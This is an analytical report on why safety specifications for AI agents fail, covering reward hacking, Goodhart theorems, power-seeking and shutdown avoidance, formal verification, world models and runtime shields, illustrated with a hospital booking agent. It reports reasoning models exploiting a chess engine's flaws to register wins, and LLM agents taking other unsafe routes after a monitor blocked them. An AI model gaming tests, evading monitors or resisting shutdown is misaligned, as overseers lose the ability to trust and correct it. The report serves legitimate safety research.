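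*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates this with an imagined AI whose goal is to make people happy. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine, then to drugs that nobody has yet listed, then to paying people to administer heroin, and then to advertising heroin. Each patch works until the AI can consider more options.

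The article gives three conditions for the problem to recur. The system must search for whatever leads to its goal, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the close alternatives, and the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because a designer who bans the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none plays the same role. The hospital is not as simple as noughts and crosses or the pump's controller.

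The more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a gap in the requirement. Suppose one plan in a thousand meets the measured limit by moving harm out of the records, and these plans outscore all the others. An agent that compares ten random plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, while an agent that compares 5,000 has a chance of over 99 per cent. The same requirement could therefore seem adequate for years and then fail after an upgrade that lets the agent compare more plans.

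This calculation assumes that the dishonest plans score higher. That seems reasonable for the hospital, because careful treatment takes staff time that could be used for more operations. In some domains, though, honest plans might score higher, since a wider search also finds better honest plans.

A commenter on the Arbital article objects that sensible developers won't build an AI that maximises an explicit goal and then patch the exceptions, because this approach looks doomed. That may be true of the most capable systems, but a constrained Markov decision process has this structure. The article suggests restricting an agent to approved kinds of strategy instead of allowing everything that isn't banned.

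### When leaving something out becomes costly

The theorems on *Goodhart's law* are more specific than the common reading that every imperfect measure must fail. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, all of which a person values, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

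The main theorem assumes that, for every level u of the person's utility U, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that nobody can push any attribute up or down for ever without the state becoming impossible or worse than u. The theorem covers any fixed objective that omits at least one attribute and rises continuously with each one it includes. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising such an objective drives utility down to u or below, however low u is.

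The proof starts from the acceptable state (one with utility of at least u) that scores highest on the objective. The agent can raise that score by reducing an omitted attribute a little further and spending the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes. The agent's highest-scoring states must therefore all be unacceptable. If the compactness condition fails, the result does not hold for some incomplete objectives.

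Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. With starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the omitted attributes to the other two, utility first rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the omitted attributes have reached zero. The objective's score rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

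The loss is modest in this version because I stop the omitted attributes at zero, whereas the theorem's losses are unlimited only if those attributes can fall much further. The theorem also assumes that the attributes always compete. In a hospital, careful treatment sometimes saves resources because patients who recover well don't come back, and to that extent the model is too pessimistic.

One remedy in the paper is to make the agent keep constant every attribute the designers forgot to mention, in which case a suitable objective can only improve things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to enforce when nobody has a list of those attributes.

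### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when increasing a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward, can never reduce the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Measured cost and true harm in the hospital example have the same defect, since C looks better than A on one and worse on the other.

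Their main theorem concerns finite environments and sets of policies that contain an open set. A set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. So a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies as the true reward does.

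This follows from the way rewards add up. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times how often the policy visits it, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function therefore defines a single direction of improvement in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change of policy raises one score and lowers the other, and an open set of policies always has room for such a change. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not prevent this, because the set of such policies also contains an open set.

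A cleaning robot illustrates the theorem. It can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If its proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces a reversal. A proxy that rewards only the attic produces one, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. But even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. That proxy scores a 50 per cent chance of cleaning the attic above certainly cleaning the kitchen, although cleaning the kitchen is worth twice as much on average.

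Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a minor correction to this result, adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. However, knowing that a safe proxy exists doesn't help designers find it, and most realistic agents have far too many policies to compare them all.

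A proxy reward also counts as hackable if it reverses the order of just one pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or no training process would ever reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so reversals that involve such policies hardly matter. They also report an experimental study by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The theorem shows that designers cannot rule out hacking on general grounds, but it does not show how often hacking will happen or how bad it will be.

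### Keeping options open

Some side effects may be common to many objectives. More staff, money or computing time would help the hospital agent with almost any task, and a requirement about waiting lists is unlikely to mention them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes this idea precise.

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. It maximises only its long-run average reward. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Only 6 of these give the highest reward to being switched off. In the other 18, staying on is optimal.

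Turner and colleagues generalise this counting argument. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, apart from the names of the states, then the action with more options is at least as good as the other under most reward functions. To define "most", they take a reward function, rearrange its values among the states in every possible way and count how often this holds. They define the power of a state as the best value an agent can achieve from it, averaged over many reward functions and adjusted for the reward for starting there. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, while a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3.

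One weakness of the theorem is that designers do not choose reward functions by shuffling them. If they deliberately give the highest reward to accepting shutdown, the optimal policy accepts it, even if the optimal policies for most other reward functions would not. The theorem is informative about objectives chosen without regard to the side effect in question, and many incomplete requirements fit that description.

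The theorem describes optimal policies, but trained systems are not optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. It also describes later work by Turner and Tadepalli that extends the result to a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also aims to extend the theory to learned policies. But *The Veto Variable* describes whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost as an open empirical question.

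Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what it will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. To support fears of a catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorem shows this. I think he is right about the theorem, because preferring three options to one does not imply taking over a hospital or the world.

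Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems will misread their goals so badly. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that a language model can fill gaps in an instruction, but its answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will behave during a task. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to win against a chess engine. When the models judged that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

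### From plain language to a formula

So far, the formula has matched what its author meant, but the author has left something out. The translation into formal language can also be wrong. People increasingly use language models for this step, which Dantas and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck in verifying agents.

They report results from a benchmark that asks language models to turn descriptions into PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning programs use to represent starting conditions and goals. The models' output usually followed PDDL's grammar, so a planning program could read it, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. This is a single planning benchmark, and translating hospital policy could be easier or harder. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low and expect further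 studies to change the numbers substantially.

A grammatically correct formula can still state the wrong requirement. In temporal logic, G means "at every moment", F means "at some moment", and an arrow means "if … then". Suppose the hospital wants every urgent patient to be seen eventually. For one patient, the rule is G (urgent → F seen). A translator might instead write F (urgent → seen), which is true if there is any moment when the patient is not urgent. If the patient is not urgent on Monday but becomes urgent on Tuesday, the hospital has already satisfied the rule on Monday and never has to see the patient.

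A verifier can produce a valid proof that the agent satisfies this faulty formula, φ′. The proof establishes "S meets φ′ in M", but everyone involved believes it establishes "S meets φ in M". Such a proof is worse than no proof if it leads the hospital to remove other checks.

The errors that go unnoticed are likely to be the dangerous ones. A formula that is too strict fails verification, so somebody investigates, but one that is too weak passes and gives nobody a reason to look again, even though an optimiser can exploit the behaviour it wrongly allows. Long specifications would remain a problem even with a much better translator. If each rule has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that ten rules are all right is only about 60 per cent. People can catch some of these errors by testing a formula on examples of good and bad behaviour, but then the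 guarantee depends partly on tests again.

### Goals that an agent can satisfy

One reply is that this pressure arises only if someone asks for a maximum. Weld and Etzioni's planner stops at the first plan it finds that achieves its goal and obeys its rules. They chose this design partly because finding the best plan can require examining every plan. A hospital could similarly ask its agent to treat at least 1,000 patients with a measured cost of at most 1.

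In the three-plan example, A and C both meet this request. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer C, which is an improvement, but it has no reason to prefer A either. Its choice depends on which plan it finds first. If the hospital raises its target to 1,200 patients, only C meets it, so the bounded goal leads to the same result as maximisation.

A bounded goal helps to the extent that ordinary, honest plans can easily meet it. This principle is useful for narrow tasks, where people know roughly what can be achieved. For harder tasks, the designers may not know whether any honest plan reaches the target. They also have to avoid rewarding the agent for being ever more certain that it has succeeded, because that gives the agent something to maximise again. Quantilisers are a more formal attempt to limit optimisation. They choose at random from the better part of a reference distribution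 of actions.

The bounded approach also doesn't address omissions that any plan can exploit. LLM agents have found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked their first choice, even in ordinary transactions with a definite end. But a system that searches less, and stops once it has a satisfactory plan, should at least find such routes less often.

### Is a limit on optimisation necessary?

Maier and colleagues go further and argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They start from the fact that training never produces exactly the system its objective describes, because the network cannot represent every function, the data are finite, and training stops before it reaches the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want, so the two will always differ.

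The effect of strong optimisation depends on how extreme that discrepancy can be. Maier and colleagues draw on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, that compare the tails of two distributions, meaning how often each produces extreme values. If the true goal has the heavier tail, very high scores mostly reflect real merit and optimisation remains useful. As the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, high scores increasingly reflect the discrepancy, and further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. In some cases, the expected value of the true goal falls without limit.

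Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves out. Nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins, and a loss of control may be irreversible, so they conclude that developers must stop optimising early or restrict what their models can represent.

The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover particular families of distributions. If nobody can measure the tail of the error, nobody can show that it is the heavier one. Imperfect training means that the discrepancy is not zero, but it could still be small. Some imperfections may even make a system safer, because a system that optimises badly finds fewer loopholes.

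Developers also can't know where to set the limit if they don't know the breaking point. Any limit they choose could be too high, unless it is so low that the system is of little use. Limiting training also wouldn't restrict how many plans the finished agent compares when it is in use, which was what mattered in the hospital.

The argument is most persuasive where mistakes are irreversible. Where people can notice and correct a problem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that they update the objective at regular intervals so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that point. If the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates, each step is guaranteed to make things better until the most important attributes matter equally. If the agent might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. The safe speed also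 depends on the person's full utility function, which nobody has been able to write down.

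## Can a model of the world support a guarantee about an agent's effects?

Even with a perfect definition of harm, a verifier needs M, the description of what the agent's actions lead to, to determine whether moving an operation from Tuesday to Friday will cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building this description explicitly and proving things about the agent relative to it. Dalrymple's employer, the British research agency ARIA, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue the idea.

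### What each part has to deliver

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself.

- The world model answers questions about what would happen after a given output from the AI. It has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for too much rather than too little.
- The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a model, such as the probability that no patient comes to harm within a year. It should reflect the level of risk that society accepts. Like a bounded goal, it has a maximum, so an agent can satisfy it completely.
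- The verifier calculates or bounds that number. The system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

The scheme does not depend on how the AI was built. A hospital could use a neural network that nobody understands and verify its booking plans against the model. This avoids having to prove anything about the network's weights, and it may be easier, because a model of the world can be much simpler than a good policy. The rules of chess, for example, are much shorter than a program that plays chess well. It is an empirical question whether a model of a hospital is also simpler than a good booking policy.

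### Levels of model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if it were successfully built. The hospital examples are this report's own.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | A booking system trained on past bookings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts next month's complications, with no visible reasons |
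| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made | A program that proposes theories of how infections spread on wards, including the published ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A diagram from delay to complication in which clinicians have checked every link |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Equations for a pump's motor, derived from physics |
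| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | The pump's total stays at or below 40 mg whatever anyone requests |

Specifications range from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything that people might want in every context. At level 1, a panel of people judges whether the system is safe. At level 2, a hospital might write "do not harm patients" and leave a black-box AI to decide what that means. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties, such as a hospital pump's dose limit. Most existing successes are at this level, including collision avoidance for robots.

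At level 4, the top layer of the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks define its difficult terms. The hospital might require staff to attend to every distressed patient, and train a network to recognise distress on video. A proof would then cover the patients the network labels as distressed, so its value depends on how well the network recognises distress. At level 5, an AI writes the specification in parts, and people audit every part. At level 6, people write a comprehensive specification by hand, which for the hospital would mean a full formal definition of harm.

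The verifiers have eleven levels. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. At level 8, the verifier can also measure how much it has covered after a finite time. At level 9, it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10, the proof is short enough for people to read.

Dalrymple and colleagues state that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Their formal definition is looser because it also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit, but a hospital cannot use an estimate that will eventually be right if it doesn't know when. They sort the levels for models and specifications into those that qualify as guaranteed safe AI, those that might, and those that fail. Every method they discuss for building a model is meant to reach level 2 or above.

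A strong part cannot make up for a weak one, so a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator is a guarantee only about the simulator. For this reason, the worked examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* need very different models. Translating a program from C to Rust requires a model of the program's permitted inputs and of what an attacker can do, while a medical diagnosis agent requires a model of human physiology and disease.

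### How small errors add up

Suppose a verifier has proved that the hospital agent harms nobody during its next n steps in the model. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, the agent harms nobody in the real hospital during those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened so far, the model is right with probability at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these probabilities shows that the model is right about all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, even if the errors are not independent. When the model is right about all n steps, the proof covers the real run.

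For an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day, the guaranteed probabilities are:

| Steps | Time | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 day | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 0.37 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 years | below 10^-43 | 0.99 |

A model of a hospital that is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 would be remarkably accurate, but it would support a useful guarantee for only about a day. A 99 per cent guarantee over a million steps requires an error rate per step, ε, near 10^-8. To establish that rate with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, the hospital would have to observe about 300 million steps without an error, which would take one agent some 800 years.

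These figures are pessimistic because most errors do no harm. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will answer a letter, usually no harm results. But to adjust the figures for this, the verifier has to identify which errors are harmless, which requires more knowledge about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an agent only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. This makes each proof easier but does not by itself stop the risk from accumulating. Ten daily guarantees of 0.90 multiply to about 0.35, the same as a single guarantee covering all ten days. The real risk can be much lower than this calculation suggests if people monitor the agent's surroundings between approvals, notice that the model has gone wrong and switch to a backup before anyone is hurt.

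ε may also rise in use, because an optimising agent tends to find the places where the model's predictions are too optimistic, just as it finds gaps in a requirement. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery agent that trained in the main corridor of a warehouse and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the data contain none of the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to treat such a route as uncertified and to keep updating its estimate of the model's error as the agent moves into new territory. This is a research agenda without a finished algorithm. According to Delgrange, current methods that verify an agent while it learns either assume an accurate model, need the full equations of the environment, or do not scale to large domains.

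### People as a set of possible behaviours

People are the hardest part of the hospital to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since it would itself amount to a general AI. They propose a nondeterministic model instead, which lists what a person might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for every response on the list.

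For example, the agent proposes to email a nurse, asking them to stop a patient's blood thinner before surgery. If the nurse stops it, the operation seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000. If the nurse misses the email, the operation seriously harms 100 in 10,000. The hospital's limit is 5 in 10,000, and its records show that nurses miss one such email in 500.

A probabilistic model gives an average risk of 0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × 100, or about 1.2 in 10,000, so the verifier approves the plan. With a nondeterministic model, the verifier must also consider the missed email on its own. If the email is missed, the risk is 100 in 10,000, so the verifier rejects the plan.

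The agent can look for a plan that is safe either way, such as operating only after the nurse confirms that the patient has stopped the drug. Some operations will then not go ahead, but the guarantee is stronger. The hospital no longer relies on the figure of one in 500, which might change once nurses receive hundreds of emails from an agent.

The new plan is safe only if nurses never confirm something they haven't done. If the list of behaviours includes false confirmations, the verifier rejects this plan too. So the designers still have to make assumptions about people by deciding which behaviours to leave out. Each behaviour they include can rule out actions that the agent could otherwise take. Supporters of the framework accept that it is most likely to fail by producing an agent that does nothing. They point to valuable tasks that need little contact with people, such as installing solar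 panels with robots that talk only from a fixed script.

### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

A verifier can use many models of the world instead of one and weight each according to the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The average of their predictions may be badly wrong if the correct member is in a minority, but their highest prediction of harm is never lower than the correct one.

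Taking the highest prediction over all conceivable theories would forbid everything, so the method drops implausible ones. It starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates these by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The main result is

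P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action and at all times.

The proof relies on the fact that the true theory generates the data. Bad luck may lower the true theory's probability, but the chance that it ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as the probability stays above that level, it exceeds α. The method keeps every theory whose probability exceeds α, so it then keeps the true theory, and the largest prediction among the kept theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

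Suppose the hospital agent proposes moving a patient to an outside clinic a few hours after surgery. Four theories about the clinic each had a prior probability of 0.25.

| Theory of the clinic | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff watch new patients closely | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Staff are sometimes slow | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| It is short of staff at night | 0.08 | 0.05 |
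| It cannot treat bleeding | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The average prediction is about 0.013. With α = 0.05, the method drops the theory that the clinic cannot treat bleeding, and the bound is 0.05. But this bound holds with a probability of only 80 per cent. To raise that probability to 99 per cent, the hospital has to lower α to just under 0.0025, which brings the theory back and raises the bound to 0.4. Requiring more confidence in the guarantee therefore makes the agent more cautious on the same data.

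Bengio and colleagues' experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a set threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The experiment compared several rules for blocking dangerous choices over 10,000 episodes. With α near 0, the rule that uses α blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and usually underestimated the risk of dangerous options. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end of the range.

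A real hospital would need far more theories, each with a smaller prior. The bound also assumes that the set is countable, that the true theory is in it and that the computer calculates the probabilities exactly. Nobody knows the prior probability of a theory they have not identified, so nobody can confirm that α is low enough. A simpler bound applies to independent samples from a fixed source, but it holds only after an unknown amount of data, and an agent's data are not independent because its actions affect what it observes next.

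The method offers some protection against the plan in which the agent moved injured patients to a clinic that kept its injuries out of the hospital's records. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when harm appears in the records. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can separate them. If α is small enough, the method keeps both. An agent could then avoid a first act of tampering, provided that tampering is harmful under the true theory. If the records become inaccurate, the theory about records will fit the data better, and the protection may disappear.

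Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit overcaution, how to approximate the probabilities with a neural network, and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in that network. If the agent found such loopholes, the problem of the imperfect proxy would recur in the safeguard itself. Bengio has since worked on Scientist AI, a design for a system that only predicts.

### Why an agent cannot safely try everything

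An agent could reduce its uncertainty by experimenting, but some experiments are irreversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show how severe this problem is for agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, which, in any environment a computer could simulate, eventually do as well as any agent could from their current position.

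They prove that for such an agent every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which roughly means that no action can bring it about any more. Because the agent's destruction is one such event, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. The theorem also covers other events, such as an accident that kills a patient. It assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

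The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some course of action seven times and never again, although it keeps having the chance. In some possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, an eighth attempt would bring maximal reward for ever. The agent would stay far below the optimum in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to make the eighth attempt and, by the same argument, every later one. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent.

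Much of the theory of learning agents assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can undo every mistake. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption may have misled researchers about safe exploration, because it excludes dangerous environments.

The theorem shows that designers have to give something up, but it doesn't predict what today's agents will do, because no practical system is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments by Bayes' rule, may stop exploring when it expects to lose more than it would gain. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the handovers die out.

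For the hospital, the mentor could be an experienced surgical manager, who has to be trustworthy but can be far from optimal. The data will then contain little about actions that careful people avoid, so the model will be least reliable for those actions. A cautious verifier would reject many of them, keeping the agent fairly close to what people already do.

### Can the verifier use the agent's own model?

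A capable agent may already have learned a model of how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a certain class of agents must have learned one, and that one can work out the model from the agent's choices alone.

The method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in two incompatible ways. For instance, the agent might have to choose at the start between two outcomes, that fewer than k of the next 100 patients reply to a letter or that k or more do, and it succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. By varying k and noting where the choice changes, an observer can estimate the reply rate.

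The theorem concerns agents that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability of some transition is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For n = 51, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11. This bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer sequences. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error was still low and fell at a similar rate. The result does not extend to agents that optimize only for the immediate next state, because they can be optimal without a world model.

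This would give a verifier a draft of M that improves as the agent becomes more capable. Richens and colleagues present it as a way to keep safety models from falling behind the agents they describe. The draft is not enough for a guarantee, for several reasons.

Rare events are the most serious gap. With the same n and δ, a transition with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 has an error bound of about 0.002, or 21 times that probability. To reduce the bound to a tenth of the true probability, n would have to be about 2.2 million. An agent can be very good at its tasks without its policy encoding how often a rare catastrophe happens, which is what the verifier most needs to know.

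The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it fully, that its rules never change, and that every state can lead back to every other. A hospital doesn't meet the last condition, because death is irreversible. The error bound also depends on the agent's competence, so someone has to establish that competence before relying on the model. Finally, a table of transition probabilities does not identify which states are harmful.

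### Is the world too complicated to model?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argues that nobody will obtain strong formal guarantees about AI systems in the physical world. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

One of his reasons is that people lack data on initial conditions. Even with perfect laws of nature, nobody could predict what will happen to a patient without knowing the patient's present state in detail. Omohundro answers that proofs do not always require a simulation. A weight on a spring keeps the same total energy E, so it never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, where k is the stiffness of the spring. An engineer who knows only an upper limit on E can therefore bound the motion forever. Omohundro also cites bridges, which engineers build with confidence by following rules that are valid within known limits.

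This is a good answer for objects that people design, such as bridges, because engineers choose the materials and leave a margin for what they don't know. Dickson's objection still applies to patients, because nobody designed the human body and medicine has no known quantity that does for it what energy does for a spring.

Dickson also holds that biology and human behaviour are too complex for formal rules to describe completely. Omohundro replies that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday life. Even if they do, using those laws to predict a patient's recovery would take an impossible amount of computation, and the simplified theories that scientists use instead rely heavily on measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that physics-based models require immense computation.

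They have three other replies to the complaint that the world is too complex. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This keeps the guarantee from overstating what is known, but it may then be too weak to justify using the agent.

Another argument is that an AI can only threaten humanity if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case the world must be predictable enough to model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this some support. However, an agent needs only one working plan, which it can adjust along the way, whereas a verifier has to bound the consequences of everything the agent might do. An agent can also cause great harm by accident, without accurate predictions.

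Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and being explicit is an advantage over informal assurances because outsiders can challenge the assumptions. But the reply doesn't show that the assumptions for a hospital can be made accurate enough.

A further objection is that every proof about software depends on trusting the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to extend the proofs to the hardware itself. Sensors, memory and processors would each come with a physics-based proof that they meet their specification, and would reveal any tampering, for instance by erasing their secret keys. Engineers would then build larger systems from these parts.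 Because they can choose hardware designs that are easy to analyse, the objection seems to be more about practical difficulty than principle. People would still have to check that each manufactured device matches its design.

Dickson also doubted that AI would make formal verification much easier before it was too late. The recent results on machine-written proofs are evidence against his doubt about proving, but they don't provide a model of a patient or a nurse.

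Omohundro wants infrastructure that provably resists attack and refuses any request from an AI unless the AI supplies a proof that the request obeys fixed rules. This aim is narrower than proving that a general agent is harmless, and Dickson's objections are weakest against it because the rules can concern the infrastructure itself. For example, engineers can state what it means for a server to keep its keys secret. But to prove that a program will never damage any other system on the internet, they would need a description of all those systems, including faults that nobody has found yet.

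Whether a safety guarantee for DNA synthesis needs a model of the world depends on what the guarantee covers. Dalrymple and colleagues count synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easy early targets, and elsewhere describe a system that rejects any sequence that could be used to produce something harmful. A synthesiser can refuse a fixed list of sequences without a model of biology, but to refuse everything that could become a pathogen, it would need the model that Dickson thinks nobody can build.

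## Can safety be enforced by checking each action before it takes effect?

Runtime enforcement uses a separate program to check each action an agent proposes against a set of rules, and to block or replace any action that breaks them. It requires no proof about the agent itself. A DNA synthesiser that checks each order against a fixed list of forbidden sequences works this way, as does the pump's controller, which rejects any request that would take the total above 40 mg. In more complicated systems, though, an action that breaks no rule can still make a later violation unavoidable.

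### Shields for agents that learn

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A program called a shield intervenes only when the agent proposes an action after which nobody could guarantee that the rules would be kept. Looking only one action ahead would not be enough, because a car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

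Engineers build a shield from a safety rule in temporal logic and a coarse model of the environment, which lists what could happen next but not how likely it is. An algorithm combines the two into a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment makes any move the model allows, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing, whatever moves the environment makes. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a state in that region.

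Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to learn to keep the water warm with little energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

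We can find the upper edge of the winning region by working backwards from an overflow, counting in whole litres:

- If the valve is open and free to close, the level can be as high as 99, because closing the valve stops the rise.
- If the valve has to stay open for one more second, 2 more litres may arrive while nothing flows out, so the level can be at most 97.
- If it has to stay open for two more seconds, the level can be at most 95.
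- If the valve is closed and the agent wants to open it, three seconds of inflow lie ahead, so the level can be at most 93.

The same reasoning sets the lower limit. The tank can lose 3 litres after the valve closes and before it may open again, so the agent may close the valve only at 4 litres or more. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield enforces these limits. At 94 litres, opening the valve breaks no rule at that moment, and the tank may well not overflow, since some water will probably flow out. The shield still blocks the action because the model includes the case in which no water flows out.

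The guarantee is another invariant. The tank starts in the winning region, every state in that region has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action keeps the tank there. The guarantee holds during and after training, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, allowing that action would create a real chance of a violation.

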